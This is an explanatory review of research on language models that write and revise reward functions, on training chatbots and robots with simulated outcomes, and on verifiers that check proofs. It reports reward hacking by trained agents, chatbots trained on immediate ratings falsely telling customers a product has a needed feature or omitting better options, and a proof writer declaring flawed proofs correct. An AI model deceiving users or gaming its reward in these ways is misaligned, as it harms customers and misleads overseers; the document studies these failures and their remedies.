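Kuaishou's auditor makes small adjustments to a ranking model but leaves its main objective unchanged. Researchers who train simulated robots have let their auditors rewrite the whole objective. A language model writes the robot's entire reward function as a short program, a policy trains on it, and the language model then reads a record of the training and rewrites the program. The language model's weights never change, so its only information about earlier attempts is in the text it receives.

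A simulator can check whether a robot arm has opened a cabinet door, but an arm moving at random may never open it, and so would learn nothing from a reward for success alone. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, such as bringing the gripper closer to the handle. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were suboptimal.

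### Eureka

Eureka uses GPT-4 to design reward functions by trial and error. Ma and colleagues took their definition of the problem from Singh, Lewis and Barto, so $F$ is again the outer measure used to choose the best reward. Singh and colleagues chose from a fixed set of rewards, whereas GPT-4 can write the reward as any program that uses the simulator's variables.

The search goes like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists variables such as fingertip positions. It writes 16 reward functions.
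2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one that runs.
3. Eureka scores the policies with $F$ and keeps the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward's code, with the values of $F$ and of each part of the reward at intervals during training.
5. It writes 16 new versions, and the cycle continues for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, so one task could need 400 training runs.

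The prompt includes advice on interpreting the training record. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If one part of the reward hardly changes during training, the robot is not learning from it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. Average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent when GPT-4 saw only the values of $F$ and not those of each part of the reward. Rewriting also worked better than generating more candidates at the start, since two rounds of 16 did better than one round of 32.

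The tests covered 29 tasks and ten simulated robots. Nine tasks came from a collection called IsaacGym, which includes walking, flying and opening a cabinet, and the other 20 used a pair of robotic hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on all nine IsaacGym tasks and 15 of the hand tasks, or 83 per cent overall. The average improvement was 52 per cent. The training settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but the final scores used the same $F$ that had guided Eureka's search, which worked in its favour.

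Most of Eureka's rewards had little in common with the human-written ones, and a few correlated negatively with them but performed much better. On some of the two-handed tasks, starting Eureka's search from the human-written reward produced better results than either that reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

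### One reward through three revisions

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a reward function for the game DoorKey that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. In DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The agent sees only the squares near it, and the game rewards it only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the game's own reward alone succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time.

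Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the first version. In simplified form, it adds these amounts to the game's own reward:

```
first time the key is picked up:         +0.20
first time the door is opened:           +0.25
each step with the key, door still shut: +0.01
each step in the last fifth of the time: -0.02
```

The third line is the mistake, because an agent earns as much by carrying the key for 25 steps as by opening the door, and opening the door ends the payments. Agents trained on this version for 500 episodes (attempts at the game) succeeded 29 per cent of the time. Haiku then received its own code, the success rate, the average reward and a short list of common mistakes, the first of which is paying a bonus at every step.

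| Version | Main changes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | | 29 |
| Second | Stops paying for carrying the key; pays for getting further across the grid than before | 67 |
| Third | Raises the key and door bonuses to 0.5; adds more bonuses for exploring | 78 |
| Final | Drops the exploration bonuses; penalises 60 steps without movement; sets the door bonus at 0.3 | 99 |

The third version partly repeated the original mistake by rewarding exploration continuously, but it still did better than the second. The jump to 99 per cent is harder to attribute to the reward code, because the final agent trained for 3,000 episodes instead of 500.

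Wang and colleagues' software can also attach warnings to the record. For example, it reports possible reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 but success is below 20 per cent. A version that succeeded 29 per cent of the time after 500 episodes should have triggered no warning under the published thresholds, so Haiku apparently repaired its first reward using only the code, the figures and the list of mistakes.

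### How much the feedback repaired

Haiku's first attempts at writing rewards had two recurring faults. One was flooding, where small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. An agent that received 0.02 for each step forward learned to walk in circles and finished about 5 per cent of its games. The other was that Haiku misread the game's interface, for instance by confusing the number that means "turn left" with a direction of movement.

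Wang and colleagues tested the loop on nine grid games and four simulated robots. These are the success rates on six of the games, averaged over ten runs:

| Game | Game's own reward (%) | One attempt (%) | Up to three revisions (%) | Human-written reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
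| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Revision helped most in games with clear intermediate steps, where the model's first reward function could be excellent or useless. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with no added reward, so revision undid only part of the harm caused by the first reward function.

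The KeyCorridor result is less reliable than it looks, because smaller reruns with the same settings, of three to five runs each, averaged between 35 and 71 per cent success. When one of these reruns was compared with a version without the reward-hacking warning, success rose from 71 to 100 per cent, apparently because false alarms had led Haiku to spoil rewards that were working.

It is also unclear how much of the repair came from the training record. Wang and colleagues varied what Haiku was told:

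| What Haiku received | DoorKey (%) | KeyCorridor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions, one attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Revisions with figures only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Revisions with figures and the list of mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Revisions with figures, list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Full instructions and list from the start, one attempt | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, followed by revisions with warnings | 94.6 | 46.5 |

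Training figures alone helped a little in one game and not at all in the other. The list of mistakes made a large difference, but it is the same for every reward, so the model could be given it before the first attempt. When the model had the list and a complete description of the interface from the start, revision raised success in DoorKey and slightly lowered it in KeyCorridor. Stronger language models gained more in KeyCorridor, where Claude Opus 5 went from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 62.7 to 77.9. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of what looked like learning from the training record was probably due to the general advice in the list.

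Feedback limited to the figures did about as well. Haiku wrote two rewards, revised the better one twice using this feedback, and kept whichever of the four performed best. With the same amount of training, agents succeeded 98.4 per cent of the time in DoorKey and 61.7 per cent in KeyCorridor. Both rates are higher than those in the last row of the table, though the differences could be due to chance.

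The clearest failure came from the simulated walking and running robots. Their tasks have no finish line, so the software recorded a success rate of zero for every policy, even though the average reward was around 2,000. This mismatch set off the reward-hacking warning in every round, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 525, compared with 882 when it was trained on the simulator's ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the warning with a check on whether scores were falling or had stalled, which ended the false alarms but brought no clear improvement.

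### Searching a tree and reusing parts

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round, so a promising idea in a poor candidate is lost. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every candidate in a tree, where each reward branches from the one it revises. The search can return to any branch, and it divides its attempts between branches that have scored well and those it has hardly tried. To revise a reward, the language model might change its structure, adjust its weights, borrow parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, or aim for a design unlike the others.

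Early in a search, nearly every candidate reward function may score zero on $F$, so RF-Agent also asks the language model how likely each one is to produce an expert-level policy. It uses this guess to help choose where to search. As the search goes on, it gives the guess less weight and relies more on the measured scores.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, break rewards into named parts and store the parts. A new reward is a weighted sum:

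$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's situation, $a$ is its action, each $m_k$ is one part of the reward function, such as a reward for keeping a cup level, and $w_k$ is that part's weight. The weights combine the language model's assessment of each part with the correlation between that part's rewards and the robot's performance during earlier training. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous set of parts and gives the language model information about what failed.

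The correlation is only a rough guide to which parts of the reward function helped. A robot that is improving for other reasons may also collect more reward from a useless part, which will then appear to have helped.

Both groups tested their systems on 17 tasks and reported large gains. For the seven IsaacGym tasks, they scaled scores so that 0 is the performance of a policy trained directly on $F$ and 1 is that of a policy trained on the human-written reward. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o for the results below, and Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reran the older systems with it.

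| Average score | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven IsaacGym tasks, tests by Gao and colleagues | 2.00 | 2.68 | |
| The same without the cabinet task | 1.19 | 1.34 | |
| Seven IsaacGym tasks, tests by Liu and colleagues | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| The same without the cabinet task | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Ten two-handed tasks, tests by Liu and colleagues (success rate) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

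Liu and colleagues' headline gains of 25.2 and 6.6 per cent over the best older system come from the third and fifth rows. The rows without the cabinet task are recalculated from the published scores. On that task the human-written reward scored 0.11 and $F$ alone scored 0.04, so a difference of 0.07 counts as a full point. MLREF's score of 0.997 therefore becomes 13.7 points, while most other results lie between 1 and 2.5. Without the cabinet task, Eureka comes first in Liu and colleagues' own tests. It also had the best score on five of the ten two-handed tasks, compared with three for RF-Agent and two for MLREF.

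MLREF may still be steadier, since its performance kept improving over the rounds while the other systems' performance fluctuated. But the choice of language model seems to matter more than the design of the search. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut MLREF's performance to 41 per cent of its usual level on average, while removing the store of parts cut it to 73 per cent.

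The loop still takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 512 candidate rewards for each two-handed task and acknowledge that their method does not reduce the number of training runs.

### Where the measure of success comes from

In Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF, people supply $F$, the test that determines which reward function is kept. The language model can write any reward function, but it cannot change $F$. The auditor's objective is therefore set by people and includes any mistakes they made in defining it.

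Some of the mistakes are easy to spot. One of the two-handed tasks is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the measure that Ma and colleagues used checks only whether the kettle's spout is close to the bucket. RF-Agent scored perfectly on this task in Liu and colleagues' tests, but a perfect score on such a measure would not show that any water reached the bucket.

Ma and colleagues found a subtler gap when they trained a simulated human figure to run. $F$ was the figure's forward speed and did not include stability. The best Eureka reward produced a fast runner. They then replaced the automatic record with feedback from a person who watched the results and described in words what to improve. When 20 people who had not worked on the project compared videos of the two runners, a large majority preferred the one produced with human feedback, which was a little slower but had a safer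 and more stable gait.

A person can also correct the reward without a language model. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that shows a user the agent's highest-scoring behaviour after each stretch of training. The user marks the parts that look wrong and can say why. A small network learns to recognise similar behaviour, and the system penalises it in the next stretch. In one test, the original reward penalised an agent for stepping forward but not for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached its goal. Marking four turns in a row as unwanted corrects that fault. The feedback in these tests came from simulated users who followed fixed rules, so the tests don't show how reliably real people would notice less obvious faults.

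By contrast, LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, does not use a human-supplied $F$. It receives a written description of the robot and the goal. One language model proposes a way to measure success, and another turns the proposal into code that scores and ranks the trained policies. LEARN-Opt does this three times to produce three scoring programs, and in each round it keeps the reward that gets the most votes from them.

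To check these invented measures, the researchers wrote their own for five tasks, such as average forward speed for a four-legged "ant". They then retrained each final reward with four new random seeds. Here are the results by the human measures, with averages taken over ten complete searches:

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt given human measures, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
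|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.01 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 4.53 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet, share of time open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Pole balancing, squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 6.88 | 3.40 |

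LEARN-Opt did about as well as Eureka, which used the human measures throughout its search. That is impressive, although the small language model used in these tests, GPT-4.1 nano, may have limited Eureka's performance. On all five tasks, an average search by either system produced a worse reward function than the simulator's default. Giving LEARN-Opt the human measures improved its average on four of the tasks, and on the ant task it also made the results much more consistent.

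The researchers also compared the judges' choices with choices based on the human measures, using 150 sets of candidate rewards. Agreement improved as the number of judges rose from one to three, but adding more judges brought no significant gain. Agreement fell when each judge used more measures, so asking a language model for more criteria did not bring its choices closer to what people wanted.

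They recommend running the search many times and keeping the best result, which beat the default reward on four of five tasks. But they used the human measures to identify the best of the ten results. Someone without such a measure would have ten rewards, most of them probably worse than an ordinary hand-written one, and would have to rely on the language model's own judges to pick the best.

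## Training chatbots and robots on simulated outcomes

Eureka and its successors could measure each policy in a simulator as soon as training ended. Other results are slower or riskier to collect. A shopper may take weeks to discover that a recommended television lacks a feature, and a robot that tries a bad grasp can break what it is holding. Because training needs thousands of such results, some designers train on the predictions of a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. This saves time and spares people the consequences of bad advice, but the system being trained also learns from the world model's wrong predictions.

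Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate what happens to customers who follow a chatbot's advice. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, simulate the results of a robot arm's movements and add an auditor that learns which simulated results to trust less.

### One television, rated twice

RLHS stands for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that evaluators give as soon as a conversation ends. For shopping advice this is too early, because the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, based mostly on what the chatbot said about the product. So a chatbot can earn a high rating by making a product sound better than it is.

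Liang and colleagues give an example with three televisions. The customer needs 8K resolution and wants the cheapest set that has it, but only the chatbot has the product details:

| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought B. A chatbot trained with RLHS recommended C, and the customer bought C.

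The researchers score each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying an item with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such item divided by the price paid. If B turns out not to be 8K, buying it scores −1, buying C scores 1 and buying A scores 0.77.

Suppose an evaluator has to choose the better of these two conversations. From the conversations alone, the first looks better because the chatbot seems to have found an 8K television for $428 less. Training on this choice makes similar false claims more likely. RLHS has the world model simulate the result of each purchase before the evaluator chooses. The evaluator might learn that the first customer's new television is not 8K, which makes the second conversation look better. Training on that choice makes honest advice more likely. The evaluator is the auditor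 here, and its update channel is the set of comparisons used to train the chatbot.

### What the chatbot can no longer influence

In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether B has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ is the utility of the purchase in that state. The first average uses $b$, the evaluator's belief after the conversation. The second uses $P$, the world model's probabilities.

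Suppose, for illustration, that B has a 30 per cent chance of being 8K. Buying it is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. If the chatbot's claim raises the evaluator's belief to 95 per cent, the purchase appears to be worth 0.9, though the television is the same. The world model does not receive the conversation, so its estimate stays at −0.4.

Liang and colleagues also prove that simulating further into the future brings the evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who could see every consequence. The proof covers the error from stopping the simulation early, but not errors in the simulated events.

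### Satisfaction and utility under each method

The researchers built three advice tasks, covering shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation concerned three options with eight features, though the records sometimes left a feature unspecified. They generated 10,000 training comparisons for each task, none of them rated by a person. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the evaluator, and also served as the world model in the main tests.

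These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot using a separate reward model, while DPO trains it without one.

| Training method | Outcome shown to the evaluator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
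| DPO | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. Yet almost all the customers were very satisfied with the service. RLHS raised utility to 0.18, which is modest even allowing for cases in which no option was suitable and the best possible score was 0. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training with hindsight raised utility.

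Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, later counted the false claims behind such results. After Llama-3-8b was trained on immediate ratings, the share of cases in which its answers included the claim that the cheapest product had the desired feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent where the records did not specify the feature, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent where they showed it was absent. The model's internal estimates of whether the feature was present did not seem to get much worse, so training had mainly changed its statements to customers.

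A more accurate reward model might not have helped. The theoretical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that chatbots learn to agree with users because evaluators prefer agreement, so even a reward model that predicted those preferences perfectly would reward agreement. RLHS gives the evaluator information that can change that preference.

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people for the human study and gave each a product requirement. Half used a Llama-3-8b chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained by RLHS. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

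| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is the most informative because it shows that people could not tell the two chatbots apart when they made their choice, which is when most rating systems collect ratings. The study is good evidence that the simulated training helped with real people's choices, although they were following an assigned requirement in a five-minute exercise, not shopping for themselves.

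RLHS also taught the chatbot to leave out information. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot called A the only suitable choice. The version of RLHS used in training reveals only the outcome of the customer's own purchase. Since A did have adjustable racks, the evaluator had no reason to mark the advice down. A fuller version also reveals information about the other options. A shop could supply that for dishwashers, but usually nobody can observe how a customer would have liked a course or restaurant they did not choose.

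### Imagined videos of a robot arm

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Several groups have trained such models inside a world model that generates video of the predicted result of each action. According to *WoVR* (2026), errors build up because the world model predicts each step from its own earlier predictions, and they get worse as the robot's policy moves away from the behaviour in the world model's training data. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), describes cases where the world model predicts success but the robot fails when it carries out the same actions.

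Kong and colleagues use imagined videos more cautiously. Their robot policy never trains on an imagined reward. The videos help to choose which recorded movements the policy should imitate:

1. For each starting scene, the researchers record five short action sequences, each lasting less than half a second. One of them, called Source, is the existing training example.
2. The world model generates a video for each sequence, and a reward model predicts the sequence's utility from the video, the instruction and the actions.
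3. The sequence with the highest predicted utility becomes a candidate to replace Source.
4. An auditor estimates the risk that the reward model has scored the candidate far too high.
5. The policy learns to imitate the recorded run of either the candidate or Source.

The auditor therefore reviews the reward model's scores, and its update channel is the robot policy's training data.

To train both models, Kong and colleagues needed to compare imagined videos with what happened. Most of their "real" executions took place in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator for robot arms, which stands in for reality here. They calculated the utility of each execution as

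$$u = (0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E)(0.35 + 0.65S)$$

where $P$ is progress on the task, $G$ is whether the robot pursued the right goal, $M$ is the quality of its grasping and placing, $E$ is steadiness and $S$ is safety, all between 0 and 1. Two caps also apply. A run that scores 0.8 for progress and goal, 0.6 for handling and steadiness, and 1 for safety has a utility of 0.73. If its safety score falls to 0.3, the formula gives 0.40, and the cap for unsafe runs reduces that to 0.339. As with the military robot, people chose these weights.

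### When a score counts as a mismatch

The auditor learns from examples that the researchers label by a fixed rule. With $\hat{u}$ as the predicted utility and $u$ as the actual one, a candidate is a mismatch if

$$\hat{u} \ge 0.58, \quad u \le 0.42 \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{u} - u \ge 0.20$$

Here is the rule applied to three invented candidates:

| What the robot did | Predicted | Actual | Gap | Mismatch? |
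|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted the cup but knocked over a bottle | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Took hold of the cup weakly | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 | No, the gap is too small |
| Put the cup down slightly off target | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | No, the actual utility is too high |

The third prediction has the largest error, but the rule lets it pass because the run was mediocre rather than bad. The rule is meant to catch examples that would teach the robot poor behaviour.

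The rule requires a candidate's actual utility, which is unknown for new candidates, so the auditor estimates the risk from other information. It is a small network with about 25,000 parameters. Its inputs are the reward model's predictions, their uncertainty, and simple measurements of the imagined video, such as brightness, sharpness and movement. A candidate replaces Source only if its predicted utility is more than 0.15 higher than Source's and its estimated risk is at most 0.50. Otherwise Source remains in the training set, and the system does not try the second-best candidate. A rejection changes that one training example but not the reward model.

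Kong and colleagues illustrate this with a physical robot arm that had to push a block across a line. Source had a predicted utility of 0.62. The top candidate's was 0.83, which cleared the margin, but its risk was 0.72, so the auditor rejected it. In recordings, both runs got the block across the line, but the rejected one hit an obstacle on the way.

### Detection and task success

In the main offline test, the reward model ranked another candidate above Source in 310 of 384 scenes. Of those 310 candidates, 23 were mismatches. The auditor gave a mismatch a higher risk than a non-mismatch about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The 20 per cent of candidates with the highest risk included 14 of the 23 mismatches, and the 20 per cent with the lowest risk included one.

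Even in the highest-risk fifth, most candidates were not mismatches, but rejecting them was still usually right because 50 of the 62 had a lower actual utility than Source. The auditor had learned something about poor runs in general as well as large scoring errors.

Accepting every candidate the reward model preferred would have replaced Source with something worse 70.6 per cent of the time. With the margin and the auditor, 53.2 per cent of the accepted replacements still lowered utility. Average utility across all the scenes was practically the same, at 0.4603 without the margin and auditor and 0.4602 with them.

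The performance of the trained policies is a better reason to use the auditor. Kong and colleagues trained OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, on 800 examples chosen in different ways, then tested it on 40 complete tasks in LIBERO. Each figure except the first is an average over three training runs.

| How the 800 examples were chosen | Replacements | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 69.00 |
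| Source only | 0 | 73.25 |
| Highest predicted utility | | 74.23 |
| The same, with the 0.15 margin | 348 | 74.78 |
| Margin, then the largest predicted advantages | 230 | 75.55 |
| Margin, then a simpler risk model | 230 | 75.65 |
| Margin and auditor | 230 | 76.25 |

Adding the auditor raised success by 1.47 percentage points over using the margin alone. Keeping only the 230 candidates with the largest predicted advantages achieved about half of that gain without the auditor, raising success to 75.55 per cent. The remaining 0.70 points are a fairer estimate of the auditor's contribution. Results were better with the auditor in all three training runs, but those runs used the same selected examples, so they do not show how much the result would vary with a different selection. The improvement over Source was uneven, with success rising from 43.0 to 48.7 per cent on the longest tasks but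 falling from 83.7 to 82.7 per cent on a group of tasks with varied goals.

On the physical robot, the researchers tested only the choice of recordings and did not train a policy. They gave the reward model recorded videos instead of imagined ones. Across 60 choices, adding the margin and auditor raised the number of runs that finished the task without a collision or similar fault from 35 to 42. This suggests that the auditor can be useful outside LIBERO, but it provides little evidence about errors in imagined videos.

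### When the simulator is wrong

RLHS does not compare simulated outcomes with real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that it can tolerate an imperfect world model, because the chatbot's words do not affect the simulated outcome and the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. One test supports this argument: when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

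However, a chatbot that cannot influence the simulator can still learn to exploit a consistent mistake in it. Suppose the world model assumes that every unspecified feature is present. Television B would then appear to be an 8K set for $1,010, and its simulated buyers would be happy. RLHS would train the chatbot to recommend B, much as immediate ratings did.

RLHS also depends on simulated customers deciding and reacting as real ones would. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios with 30 people each. The evaluator model's choice of the better chatbot matched the majority's in all ten scenarios, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95 per cent of the time. But those people were also assigned a requirement, so the check left out much of what real customers decide.

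*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model part of a conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. Among customers who never paid, 25.1 per cent of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45 per cent of real customers and 75 per cent of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. Telling the model that it could lose interest roughly corrected the average, but made simulated buyers and non-buyers more reluctant by similar amounts, so the simulated buyers seemed less interested than the real ones.

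A chatbot trained on such customers would learn to overestimate how well pressure works. Hindsight would penalise it for selling unsuitable products, but not for using pressure that would drive real customers away. Chen studied one company and used language models to classify the messages, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Hindsight simulation may not improve as AI becomes more capable, although Liang and colleagues expect it to. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks and found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to people, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave overly positive ratings.

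Designers cannot correct the errors in simulated feedback by lowering every score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made an AI agent look less successful than it was on the hardest tasks and more successful than it was on moderately difficult ones. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges predicted which parts of a personalised research report its user would like no better than if they had always given the more common answer.

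The robot auditor deals with simulator errors directly, because it learns from cases in which the imagined and actual results differ. It can recognise only the kinds of error it was trained on, and it may become outdated as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system that reduces this problem by feeding the updated policy's runs back into the world model. *HaWMPO* (2026) gives doubtful videos less influence on training instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. Its reliability model also learns from human-designed signals, which may miss some kinds of error.

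### How much real outcome data each system needs

RLHS used no real customer outcomes in training, and the people in the human study only tested the finished chatbot. Training could rely on simulated outcomes because the researchers had invented the products and knew every feature specified in the records. Advice about a career or a medical treatment has no such records, so a simulator would have to predict consequences that nobody had written down.

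The robot system needed far more data. Kong and colleagues used 32,000 pairs of executions and imagined videos to train and test the reward model and auditor, then another 4,000 to produce the 800 training examples. Those executions were easy to run in the LIBERO simulator. On a physical arm, the movements would take less than four hours, but someone would have to put the objects back in place before each execution.

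The imagined videos saved no executions in this experiment either, because the researchers had already run all five candidates in every scene. Choosing the best candidate from those results would have given an average utility of 0.487, compared with 0.460 for the auditor's choices and 0.444 for Source. The trained models would save executions later if a laboratory could use them to imagine many candidates and run only the few it selected.

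A shop could combine the two approaches by keeping RLHS's simulated customers and training an auditor on a smaller number of real purchases and returns. The auditor's job would be to find the products and sales tactics for which simulated satisfaction was higher than real satisfaction. The shop would also need records of customers who left without buying. Chen proposes using conversations with such customers to train more realistic simulators.

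## A proof-writing model whose verifier is itself checked

An auditor has to find the faults in a mathematical proof by reading it, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on any later outcome that the auditor could wait for or simulate. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in which one language model writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and another, called the verifier, reads and scores them. The verifier is the auditor, and its score is the proof writer's reward, so the proof writer can learn to make any kind of mistake that the verifier regularly misses.

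Developers had mostly trained models on mathematics by comparing the models' final answers with known ones. But a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, for instance when two errors cancel out, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. Shao and colleagues add that models trained this way judged proofs poorly and often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws.

### The right score for the wrong reason

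To train the auditor, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound argument with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. The auditor read each problem and proof without a reference solution, listed the faults and gave a score of its own. At first its reward was

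$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}$$

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the auditor's score and $s$ is the mathematicians' score. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the report follows the required layout and 0 if it does not.

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose the fourth line of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the mathematicians scored the proof 0. An auditor that also scores it 0 earns the full reward whether it reports the division or objects to the second line, which is correct. Training therefore does not discourage invented faults. A proof writer that relied on the mistaken objection to revise its work would change a correct line and leave the error in place.

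Shao and colleagues' remedy was a third model, the meta-verifier. Mathematicians graded a set of the auditor's reports, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the report, then checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the score fits the faults. A report in which every fault is real normally earns 1, a mixture of real and invented faults earns 0.5, and a report with only invented faults earns 0. The auditor's reward became

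$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms multiply, the auditor that objected to the second line now earns nothing, however accurate its score.

The meta-verifier has an easier job than the auditor, since checking a complaint about a specific line is quicker than searching a whole proof for errors. But it does not look for faults that the auditor missed. Under its instructions, it must accept a report of no faults even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalises a missed fault, and only when the fault changes the score. If a proof has three fatal errors, an auditor that reports one of them can still earn the full reward.

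With the meta-verifier in the reward, the average quality rating of the auditor's reports on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the auditor's scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied those ratings, and training had rewarded the auditor for raising them, so they are weak evidence that mathematicians would see the same improvement. The auditor had not simply stopped reporting faults, because that would have made its scores less accurate, but it could have raised its ratings by reporting only the most obvious fault in each proof.

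### What the proof writer earns for admitting a flaw

When Shao and colleagues asked the proof writer to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate auditor could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

$$R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

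Here $R_Y$ is the auditor's score for the proof, also written $s$. The writer's score for its own proof is $s'$, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is now the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The table gives the reward when the layout is correct and any faults the writer reports are real.

| Auditor's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
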